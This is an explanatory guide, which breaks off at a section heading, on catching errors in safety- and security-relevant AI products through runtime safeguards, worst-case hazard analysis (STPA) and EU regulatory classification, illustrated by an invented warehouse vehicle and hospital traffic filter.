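# Catching system errors in safety- and security-relevant AI products: runtime safeguards and worst-case analysis

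## What has to be caught, and in which products

Some AI products are meant to protect people or computer systems, and an error in one can remove that protection or cause other damage. On 18 November 2025, a faulty data file for a bot-detection model run by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for the websites that use its services, interrupted a large part of the web for about three hours. The network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes (2025) listed X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected services. Cloudflare (2025) reported that no attacker was involved.

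A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or contains an error before it causes harm. Where to put one depends on how a small defect turns into an accident.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines "failure", "error" and "fault" separately, though everyday speech uses them almost interchangeably. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

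Suppose a driverless warehouse vehicle brakes when its camera model detects a person. The model gives each detection a score between 0 and 1, and the vehicle should brake when the score for "person" reaches 0.5, but a technician types 0.95 instead. That setting is a fault. It can stay dormant for weeks while every worker who crosses an aisle stands upright in good light and scores 0.98. When someone crouches beside a pallet and scores 0.8, the fault produces an error, because the software holds the value "path clear" while a person is in the path. If the vehicle then drives on, the error has affected its behavior in the outside world, and the vehicle has failed.

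Many errors never cause a failure. The next camera picture may overwrite the wrong value before the controller uses it, or a laser scanner may independently find the crouching worker. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error causes a failure depends on how much redundancy the system contains and whether the system ever needs the part of its state that is wrong.

The chain also repeats from one component to the next, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever receives its output. The missed detection is a failure of the camera model and an external fault for the braking controller. For the vehicle as a whole, it remains an internal error until the vehicle acts on it. A designer can therefore intervene at several points. A range check can reject the value 0.95 before the vehicle loads it. A second sensor can contradict "path clear" before the controller relies on it.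 A pressure-sensitive bumper can cut the motor on contact, which is too late to prevent the failure but may still prevent a serious injury.

A correct output can also be a failure if it comes at the wrong time, such as a detection that arrives too late to brake. A failure is signalled if the system detects that it has lost a function and warns its users. Otherwise it is unsignalled, and people go on relying on a protection they no longer have. The warning mechanism can also fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss.

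### Wrong settings

A misconfiguration is a wrong setting, data file, threshold, permission, prompt or model version in a system whose code may be correct. Avižienis and colleagues class configuration faults among those that people introduce while a system is in use. They add that such faults usually require an existing weakness. In the warehouse, the weakness is that the software accepts 0.95 without a check, which the developer can fix regardless of who typed the number.

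In an AI product, configuration reaches well beyond the settings menu:

| Setting | What it determines | Example of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model runs | An update installs a model trained for a different camera |
| Feature list | Which inputs the model takes, and in what order | Two columns change places, so the model takes packet counts for durations |
| Threshold | The score at which the product acts | 0.95 in place of 0.5 |
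| Calibration | How raw scores become probabilities, or image positions become distances | The camera moves to a lower mount, and every distance comes out too long |
| Prompt | The instructions given to a language model | A new version lacks the sentence that forbids closing a connection without approval |
| Tool permissions | What an AI agent can do in other systems | An agent that should only read firewall rules can also rewrite them |
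| Monitor switch | Whether the check on the model runs at all | A technician turns it off for a test and leaves it off |

A wrong value for the monitor switch causes no failure by itself, but it removes the warning that would have come with the next failure. The provider, who develops the product and places it on the market, is responsible for some of these settings, and the deployer, who uses the product, is responsible for others. Here the deployer is the warehouse or the hospital.

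### Safety, security, and products built for neither

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines safety in terms of the harm a system may do to its environment, and security in terms of the harm the environment may do to the system. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, makes the same distinction. One incident can involve both kinds of harm. For example, an intruder who raises the vehicle's threshold breaches its security and makes it less safe for the worker in the aisle.

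A safety function is meant to prevent or reduce harm to people's health and safety or to property. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words, and the provider's intended purpose determines whether a function qualifies. A security function is meant to protect systems, data or premises against hostile acts.

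Many products have neither purpose but can still hurt someone. European law uses the term "safety component" both for a part with a safety function and for a part whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but in some designs a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The draft treats systems that time lift doors or aim crop sprayers the same way. A system that only plans heating hours around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its worst malfunction would mean a cold house or a high bill.

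A provider who looks only at the product's stated purpose will therefore miss some of the danger. The European Commission notes that even a component built for cybersecurity can endanger people when it fails.

### The vehicle and the traffic filter

Two invented products serve as examples from here on. The first is a warehouse vehicle that carries pallets along aisles it shares with workers. A camera at the front takes several pictures a second, a trained model marks and scores the people in each picture, and a controller applies the brakes when a score reaches a threshold. The camera model has a safety function. The vehicle must never keep driving towards a person in its path, even when the camera has failed or the program has crashed. Braking for a shadow is less serious, but if it happens every few minutes, the owner has a reason to raise the threshold.

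A collision can happen without any error by the model. If the model detects a person correctly but the vehicle is already too close to stop, nothing has malfunctioned, and Poretschkin and colleagues leave that case outside functional safety, their term for protection against the effects of a malfunction. The provider still has to deal with it through speed limits and braking distances, and checks on the model's output won't reveal it.

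The other product filters a hospital's network traffic. A model scores each connection for signs of an attack, and the filter blocks every connection whose score passes a threshold. Its security function is to keep intruders away from patient records and from the machines on the wards. Laboratory results, scans and bedside alarms travel over the same network, so the filter must never cut off traffic on which a patient's treatment depends. Nobody can reasonably demand that it catch every attack, but it must never stop filtering without somebody knowing.

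The two products differ most in what they can do when something is wrong. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without unacceptable risk. The vehicle is usually in a safe state when it is standing still with the brakes on. The filter has no obvious safe state, because blocking everything interrupts treatment and passing everything lets the intruder in.

### Why the model needs safeguards outside itself

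In conventional software, a missing file or a value of the wrong type often raises an error, and the program stops or logs the error. A trained model, however, computes an output for any input of the right shape. If grease covers the lens, the camera model still returns a list of detections on time and in the correct format, and the list may be empty. An empty list is also the right answer for an empty aisle, so the output doesn't show whether the aisle is clear or the lens is blocked, and neither case raises a software error.

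A model can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why vision systems built by machine learning will never be perfect. Training data have gaps, and the people who label them make mistakes. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. Models also pick up accidental regularities. For example, one system meant to distinguish bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Such a model can be confident and wrong when the background fits its answer but the animal does not.

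A deeper difficulty, according to the report, is that a learned component has training examples in place of the written specification engineers give an ordinary component, and those examples can never cover every possible input. When the model misses the crouching worker, an investigator may find no faulty code, only too few crouching people in the training pictures.

Better models help only up to a point. Suppose the vehicle's camera takes 20 pictures a second over an eight-hour shift, or 576,000 in total, and the model gets 99.99 percent of them right. It still gets about 58 wrong per shift. These errors are likely to occur in consecutive pictures, because whatever confuses the model in one picture, such as an odd posture or a reflective jacket, is usually still there in the next. Isolated errors might do no harm, because the next picture would correct each one.

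For this reason, the textbook chapter *Safety* advises developers to treat every learned model as an unreliable component and to build a system that stays safe when the model is wrong. It uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve keeps the pressure from reaching that point, even in a tank with thinner walls. Making a model more accurate is like thickening the walls, in that it makes mistakes rarer but doesn't reduce the consequences of each one.

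Bloomfield and Rushby draw a similar conclusion from their experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control. When engineers can give only weak assurance for one component, another must compensate, for example a "guard" that checks behaviour at runtime and is simple enough to verify thoroughly. They found that the corporate and national frameworks for advanced AI they examined relied on adjusting the model, which in their view resembles "the fox guarding the henhouse", and did not mention an architecture with such a guard or other compensating component.

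The case for outside checks is strong, but they can be hard to build. A simple test can detect a dead camera or a picture full of defective pixels, but Poretschkin and colleagues warn that conventional methods often fall short for complex inputs. For example, they would not detect that someone is speaking to a speech recogniser in the wrong language. Some checks therefore have to use machine learning too, such as a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. According to the National Academies, these detectors also miss cases. A network learns to represent only the features that its training task required, so the detector can miss a new kind of object that differs only in other features. A second learned component is worth having if it tends to fail in different cases from the first, and a provider has to show that it does.

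### Prevent, detect, contain, recover

A complete set of safeguards has four jobs. The first is prevention, which keeps faults out of the running product. For the vehicle, this can mean software that rejects thresholds outside an agreed range or model versions that have not passed their tests with the installed camera.

Detection means finding the errors that arise anyway. A monitor does this by watching the AI component at runtime and signalling when its output should not be trusted. It might compare the current detections with those from the preceding pictures, as Poretschkin and colleagues suggest, and raise the alarm if a person two metres ahead vanishes from one picture to the next. In the hospital, it might track the share of connections that the filter blocks and react when that share jumps within a minute.

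Containment keeps the error from turning into harm. The fallback is what the system does after a monitor gives its signal. For a brief and manageable disturbance, Poretschkin and colleagues recommend that the product keep a basic function going, for example by working briefly from its last reliable picture of the surroundings. If the disturbance lasts or the risk can't be controlled, the product has to go to a safe state. The transition to that state also has to be designed, because a robot vacuum cleaner can simply switch off, while a driverless vehicle in motion may have to slow down gradually and give warning signals. The hospital's filter could fall back on a short list of fixed rules that always let treatment traffic through.

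Recovery restores correct service. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish rollback, which returns the system to a saved state from before the error, from rollforward, which takes it to a new state free of the error. Both leave the fault in place. A vehicle that restarts with the threshold still at 0.95 will miss the next crouching worker too, so somebody has to find and correct the wrong setting. Avižienis and colleagues also warn about redundancy that hides failures. If a spare camera takes over whenever the main one drops out, and nobody is told, the vehicle may be running on its last camera.

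None of the four jobs succeeds every time. Coverage measures how effective a safeguard is. For error handling, it is the probability that the safeguard works, given that the error has occurred. Coverage falls when the safeguard itself contains faults, or when the faults that occur differ from the ones the designers expected. For example, two cameras protect against a broken lens, but if both feed the same model with the same wrong threshold, both will miss the same person.

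## Finding out whether the law requires safeguards

No European Union (EU) law requires safeguards in every AI product. The detailed duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply only to systems it classes as "high-risk", and many protective products fall outside that class. Other laws may still apply to them. Because the warehouse vehicle is a machine, it must stop when part of a protective device fails, whether or not it contains AI. The hospital's traffic filter is probably not high-risk, even though its failure could harm patients. Its provider's main duties come from a cybersecurity law.

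*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed some of these answers when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It clarified which parts count as safety components, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and moved AI in machinery from the AI Act's own requirements to machinery law. Legal advice from before that date may be wrong on all three points.

### A decision procedure

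A provider can settle most of the matter with six questions.

1. Does the product serve only military, defence or national security purposes? The AI Act then does not apply, and the rules of the armed forces or agencies concerned do.
2. Is the AI system a safety component of a product, or a regulated product in itself? Either a protective purpose or a dangerous failure is enough to make a part a safety component.
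3. Does one of the product laws in Annex I of the AI Act cover the product, and does that law call for assessment by an outside body? A safety component in such a product is high-risk.
4. Does that product law stand in Section A or Section B of Annex I? Under Section A, which includes lifts, toys and medical devices, the provider must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Under Section B, which includes cars, aircraft and now machinery, the requirements reach the provider through the product's own law.
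5. Does the system have one of the uses in Annex III, such as protecting the electricity supply? It can then be high-risk even if no product law in Annex I covers it.
6. Which laws apply regardless of the AI Act? A machine must meet machinery law, and a connected product must meet cybersecurity law.

Providers who conclude that their product is not high-risk still have to answer the last question. For both example products, it matters most.

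The European Commission's guidelines on classification are still in draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and held a consultation until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities to start from them, so a provider who departs from them needs written reasons. The draft also predates the July amendments, which prevail wherever the two differ.

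### What makes a part a safety component

The legislators amended the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14) of the AI Act because, they explain, the old one left providers unsure and risked classifying harmless systems as high-risk. Two new paragraphs in Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarify which systems count as safety components. Paragraph 1a excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its purpose.

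Suppose the warehouse vehicle also has an AI route planner, which its maker sells as a way to save time. If the planner's worst malfunction is a detour, paragraph 1a excludes it. If a malfunction could send the vehicle at full speed through an area where people work on foot, and nothing else would slow the vehicle down, paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion, however the maker describes the planner.

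Article 3(14) covers failures that endanger "the health and safety of persons or property", but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. A convenience system that could destroy a warehouse full of goods without hurting anyone therefore meets the definition in Article 3(14), but paragraph 1a may exclude it. The text does not settle which provision takes precedence.

To decide whether a system has a safety function, the European Commission looks at the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. To decide whether a failure would be dangerous, it looks at the system's architecture and at what happens when parts of it fail. Under its draft, failures include missed detections, false alarms, loss of function, gradual drift and late outputs. The danger must be more than theoretical, and financial loss, reputational damage and inconvenience do not count. A provider whose product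 has no protective purpose therefore needs at least a rough analysis of the product's worst outcomes to know which law applies.

Some safeguards are also safety components, because the draft treats supervising another system's safety function as a safety function. If the vehicle's maker adds a learned novelty detector to monitor the camera model, the maker has to classify the detector too. A fixed range check that rejects a threshold of 0.95 is ordinary software rather than an AI system, so the maker doesn't have to classify it, though machinery law still applies to it.

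### When an outside body has to assess the product

A safety component in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment. In a conformity assessment, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product meets the legal requirements. For simple products with low risks, the manufacturer can do this alone. For others, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) checks the design, the production or both.

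Some product laws let the manufacturer do without the notified body if it follows harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's draft, the product's AI safety component is high-risk even if the manufacturer takes this option, because the law still singles out the product for stricter scrutiny. Under the 2026 regulation, the option remains available when the component is high-risk, so a provider can lawfully assess a high-risk system without a notified body.

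Under new paragraph 1c of Article 6, an outside assessment does not make a product high-risk if the law requires it solely because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a traffic filter with a Wi-Fi antenna does not become high-risk just because the antenna must be tested for interference.

### The traffic filter and critical infrastructure

Annex III covers sensitive uses of AI, including biometric identification and recruitment. Point 2 covers safety components in critical infrastructure. RTR, the Austrian communications regulator, lists the infrastructure areas as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

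The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) identifies three conditions in the Commission's draft, all of which must hold for a system to be high-risk. The system must be a safety component, its use must fall in one of the listed areas, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity" that a member state has designated under a separate directive. The same system can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another. The provider may not know whether a customer is designated, because the customer need not disclose this and can instead demand high-risk compliance in its procurement documents.

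The hospital's filter does not meet the condition about the area of use. Point 2 does not list health care, so it does not cover the filter, even if the hospital is a critical entity.

A further reason comes from Recital 55 of the AI Act, which excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity from the safety component category. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles.) The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* applies the recital to a system that monitors an electricity grid's network traffic for signs of an attack. The Commission does not consider that system high-risk.

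A provider who sells the hospital's filter to a grid operator can cite recital 55, but it also needs to show that a wrong block would not endanger anyone. The system in the Commission's example only alerts security staff and runs independently of the equipment that controls the grid, whereas a filter that blocks connections could cut off a command to that equipment. The Court of Justice has also held that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's articles, and paragraph 1b of Article 6 contains no exception for cybersecurity.

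The Commission's draft applies the exclusion in recital 55 only to critical infrastructure, and accepts that a cybersecurity part can be a safety component of a regulated product. Suppose a manufacturer builds the filter into a bedside monitor, where a wrong block could silence an alarm. The filter is then a safety component of a medical device, and it is high-risk if the monitor's risk class requires assessment by a notified body. If the same filter runs as a separate box on the hospital network, it is not part of any product covered by Annex I and is therefore not high-risk, even though a wrong block could silence the same alarm.

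### What the provider of a high-risk system owes

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and keep it up to date. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. It must also estimate the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and revise the analysis when new risks appear in data from the field. The Act does not prescribe a method for finding the risks.

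Misuse here includes ordinary human behaviour that the provider could have predicted. For example, a warehouse might raise the vehicle's threshold to stop it braking for shadows. A provider subject to Article 9 could not dismiss this as the customer's fault, because the product's false alarms gave the customer a reason to do it.

Article 9 also ranks the remedies. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as that is technically feasible. It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual is therefore a poor substitute for software that rejects the value 0.95. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information.

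Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it runs. The provider must enable them, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to notice anomalies, disregard or override an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The stop procedure suits the vehicle better than the filter, which has no obvious safe state.

The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. The wording on redundancy is weaker. It says only that providers "may" use redundancy to make a system robust, and it gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples.

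Article 15 therefore requires resilience, and redundancy and fail-safe plans are possible ways to achieve it. Recital 75 also offers fail-safe plans as an example, describing them as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. An assessor can't use Article 15 to demand a second camera, but can ask what happens when grease covers the first one. A provider with no second sensor, monitor or fallback will struggle to show that the system is as resilient as possible.

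Article 15 contains other duties that bear on safeguards:

- The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions.
- The system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its behaviour, including, where appropriate, attacks through manipulated training data or deceptive inputs.
- If the system goes on learning after sale, the provider must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs.

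A customer who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. Under a duty that the 2026 amendments strengthened, the original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and access they will give, although the law exempts most free and open-source components. Breaching either rule can now lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

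### Machinery law and the vehicle

The vehicle's camera model is clearly a safety component. The European Commission's examples of safety components include a vision system that detects people in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop. It is less clear whether the camera model is also high-risk, because that depends on the requirement for outside assessment.

The relevant product law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that require third-party assessment. Two of them concern safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", either in a separate safety component or embedded in a machine.

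The Machinery Regulation contains no explicit technical definition of self-evolving behaviour (Cristal Standards, 2025). On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. The vehicle's model stays fixed between updates, so it would not be covered. On a wide reading, the term covers any behaviour learned through training, so the camera would need an outside assessment.

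Whether the camera's AI is high-risk may depend on how the camera reaches the market. Makers of products on a further list in the Machinery Regulation can avoid a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. This list includes protective devices that detect the presence of people. A company that sells the camera separately to vehicle makers sells such a device, and under the Commission's draft that is enough to make its AI high-risk. If the vehicle maker develops the camera itself and builds it in, the product on the market is the vehicle. Driverless warehouse vehicles are not on the list, so the answer again depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". A maker who relies on the narrow reading should record its reasons and plan for the possibility that an authority disagrees.

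Articles 9, 14 and 15 of the AI Act no longer apply directly even to a high-risk camera, because the 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B of Annex I. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation has strict requirements of its own that do not depend on the AI classification. Several of them fit the misconfigurations described earlier. In the text of the European Union:

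- If a component of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start.
- Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and only an intentional action may adjust them.
- If the power supply or network connection fails, protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and the machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled and dangerous way.
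- If a machine has a mode in which it runs with a protective device disabled, selecting that mode must block all other modes and allow dangerous functions only under reduced risk and while the operator holds down a control. If this is impossible, other measures must make the area safe.
- Where fitting a part wrongly could cause danger, the design must make the likely mistakes impossible. If that can't be done, the maker must put a warning on the part or its housing.
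- The emergency stop must work at all times, and it is a backup to the other protective measures, never a substitute for them.

The rule on failed components requires a stop, whereas Article 15 of the AI Act only suggests a fail-safe plan. If the technician turns off the monitor for a test and forgets to turn it back on, the rule on disabled devices calls for a special mode with its own restrictions, so the vehicle could not simply return to normal work.

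These rules are harder to apply to a model that works as designed but gives the wrong answer. If the camera returns an empty list because of a greasy lens, its electronics have not failed. The maker then has to consult the broader requirements for control systems, under which neither faults nor errors in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. The same part of the Machinery Regulation forbids changes to settings or learned rules that could create such a situation. It also requires that a record of safety software versions uploaded after sale be kept for five years.

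Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow correction at all times. Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. The warehouse vehicle shares its aisles with workers, so it needs detection devices.

The manufacturer must also include foreseen software updates in its risk assessment. If somebody else changes the machine, physically or digitally, in a way the manufacturer did not plan, that person may take over the manufacturer's duties. This happens when the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs significant new protective measures. A warehouse that installs its own detection model could become responsible for a new conformity assessment.

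### Cybersecurity law and the filter

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies to the traffic filter, with or without AI, and to the vehicle if the vehicle communicates with a warehouse system.

Several of its essential requirements can work as safeguards, and each applies as far as the provider's risk assessment shows it to be relevant. The product must come with a secure default configuration and a way to return to it. It must protect its programs and settings against unauthorised changes and report corruption. Its essential functions must remain available after an incident, and it must limit the harm it does to services on other devices and networks. It must also record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data and functions.

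The Cyber Resilience Act puts firewalls and intrusion detection or prevention systems in a class that needs outside assessment. The filter's provider will therefore probably need either a notified body's assessment or a European cybersecurity certificate. This doesn't make the filter high-risk under the AI Act, because the Cyber Resilience Act isn't among the product laws listed in Annex I.

These requirements clearly cover an intruder who changes the filter's threshold. They may not cover an administrator who mistypes it, because the law is about cybersecurity risk and the administrator has permission to change the setting. A provider might also argue that the hospital is responsible for the wrong value. But the requirements on available functions and on harm to other services don't mention an attacker, which suggests that they cover the administrator's mistake too. No provision plainly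 requires the filter to let bedside alarms through when its model is wrong.

Two other laws reduce the gap. Hospitals above a certain size have duties under the EU's network security directive, NIS 2, including planning for business continuity and checking suppliers, and they can pass these duties on in their contracts. The EU's new product liability rules, which treat software as a product, apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If a defective filter injures a patient, its maker may have to pay compensation even if no law required the missing safeguard.

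The 2026 regulation also added Article 42(3) to the AI Act, under which a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The provider therefore does not have to prove cybersecurity compliance twice, but the presumption does not cover accuracy or resilience against ordinary faults. It does not help with either example product, because the separate filter is not high-risk and Article 15 no longer applies directly to the vehicle. It can help the provider of a connected controller for a gas appliance.

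The duties start at different times:

| Date | What begins to apply | Example product affected |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Filter; vehicle if connected |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Vehicle |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems under Annex III | Neither; possibly the filter in an electricity grid |
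| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Filter; vehicle if connected |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, and matching rules for machinery | Vehicle, if its camera is high-risk; filter, if built into a medical device that needs a notified body |

### Other fields

Elsewhere, obligations vary in both form and content. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning, and the 2026 regulation requires the EU to take the AI Act's requirements into account when writing many of its further aviation rules. UN regulations set conditions for approving road vehicles in the countries that apply them. EU law governs medical devices in the EU, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them in the United States. For industrial control, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency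 (CISA) and partner agencies issued joint advice in December 2025. Armed forces set their own rules, such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 and the British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936.

| Field and document | Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) | Monitor whether the system stays within its operating limits, and mitigate the risk that remains after testing | Advice; EASA proposed more formal guidance in November 2025 |
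| Automated vehicles: UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | Ask the driver to take over, and bring the car to a stop with minimal risk if the driver does not respond | Condition of approval |
| Medical devices, EU: Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Reduce the risks from a single fault in a programmable system as far as possible | Law |
| Medical devices, US: FDA guidance on planned changes to AI | Describe future model changes in advance, with the tests each must pass and the risks it brings | Advice; an authorised plan sets the terms for later changes |
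| Industrial control: CISA and partners' principles for AI in operational technology (2025) | Keep people in the loop, and add fail-safe mechanisms so that an AI failure does not disrupt critical operations | Advice |
| Weapons, US: Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, minimise failures that cause unintended engagements, and be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves | Binding within the department; some systems need senior approval |
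| Weapons, UK: JSP 936 (2024) | Manage safety, security and human control throughout the system's life | Binding within the ministry |

The UN rule is the most specific about behaviour after an error, since it names the fallback and what triggers it. Most of the other documents describe an aim and leave the mechanism to the developer. A provider who sells into several fields can't assume that a design acceptable in one will be acceptable in another, because a fallback that stops a car on a road, for example, would be no use in an aircraft.

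### Simplification or a gap until 2028

The legislators presented the 2026 regulation as simplification without a loss of protection. They justified the delay by saying that the standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. More than 110 EU businesses were also among those who had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

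EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that, to avoid duplication, a machinery manufacturer should in principle no longer need one assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. However, EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on delegated acts that do not yet exist.

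European Digital Rights, a network of civil society organisations, called the Commission's wider digital package of November 2025 a major rollback of EU protections. The objection has a clear basis on timing, because the duties for Annex III systems start 16 months later than originally planned and those for Annex I systems a year later.

Some products will have less protection than others in the meantime. The vehicle's maker must meet the rules on failed components, disabled protective devices and emergency stops from January 2027. Until August 2028, the main gap will be the duties specific to AI, such as those on training data quality, declared accuracy and oversight of a model's outputs. These duties matter for the crouching worker, because a working camera can still miss him. An AI safety component in a water supply may not be covered by any comparable product law, so the delay until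 December 2027 leaves a larger gap for such systems.

Even after these dates, high-risk systems that were already on the market when the duties began will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Union extended this exemption from individual units to whole models, so a company that lawfully sells a single AI controller for lifts in July 2028 can go on selling identical controllers for years without meeting the new requirements. It is still undecided whether the delegated acts will give machinery a similar exemption.

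Another difference for machinery, which has no end date, is that the delegated acts need not reflect Article 26 of the AI Act. That article requires deployers to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and to suspend its use when it presents a risk. The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the system itself and its duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The warehouse is still bound by general law on work equipment, which was not written for a model whose threshold an employee can change.

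Beyond machinery, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit AI Act duties for products in Section A because their own laws already protect people equally well. Providers of lifts or medical devices therefore can't yet know exactly which duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15 will apply to them in 2028.

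## Listing the worst-case outcomes

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a search for foreseeable risks but prescribes no method, and it does not cover many protective products. Providers of those products still need a method, because they can only build safeguards against outcomes they have thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this search one of the hardest and most failure-prone parts of safety engineering. By their account, the software problems behind modern aircraft accidents came from safety requirements that did not cover every hazard, never from a failure to check the software against those requirements. For example, the developers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor before the aircraft's fatal crashes.

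System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, gives a provider a procedure to follow. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat an accident as a loss of control over a system, which can happen even when every part works. In one of their examples, a car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with a security device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, no component failed, but the ferry's motion triggered the device, and ferry service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

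With one addition for configuration, the procedure has five steps:

1. Name the losses that nobody may suffer.
2. Name the states of the system that can lead to those losses.
3. Draw who or what controls what.
4. For each control action, ask four questions about how it could do harm.
5. Write down the causal path, including each configuration item that could start it.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is anything that a person or organisation with a stake in the product finds unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas advise asking each stakeholder what they value and turning each answer into a loss. For the hospital's traffic filter, patients, clinicians and managers might name three:

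- A patient dies or comes to harm.
- Outsiders read or alter patient records.
- The hospital cannot treat its patients.

None of these mentions the filter, the model or the threshold. Naming a cause this early would narrow the search to that cause.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. The provider can't control whether an intruder is active tonight or whether a patient's heart stops, but it can influence the state of the network when that happens. The filter has three main hazards:

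- Traffic on which a patient's treatment depends does not arrive in time.
- Hostile traffic reaches patient records or the machines on the wards.
- The filtering has stopped or weakened, and nobody responsible knows.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and noting the losses each can cause. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should specify what unsafe means.

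Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "treatment traffic must arrive in time". A further constraint covers the case in which the hazard occurs anyway, such as "if treatment traffic stops, somebody must find out and restore it". Neither constraint specifies a solution, because a provider who writes "install a second filter" at this stage may never consider a cheaper or better measure.

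### Who controls what

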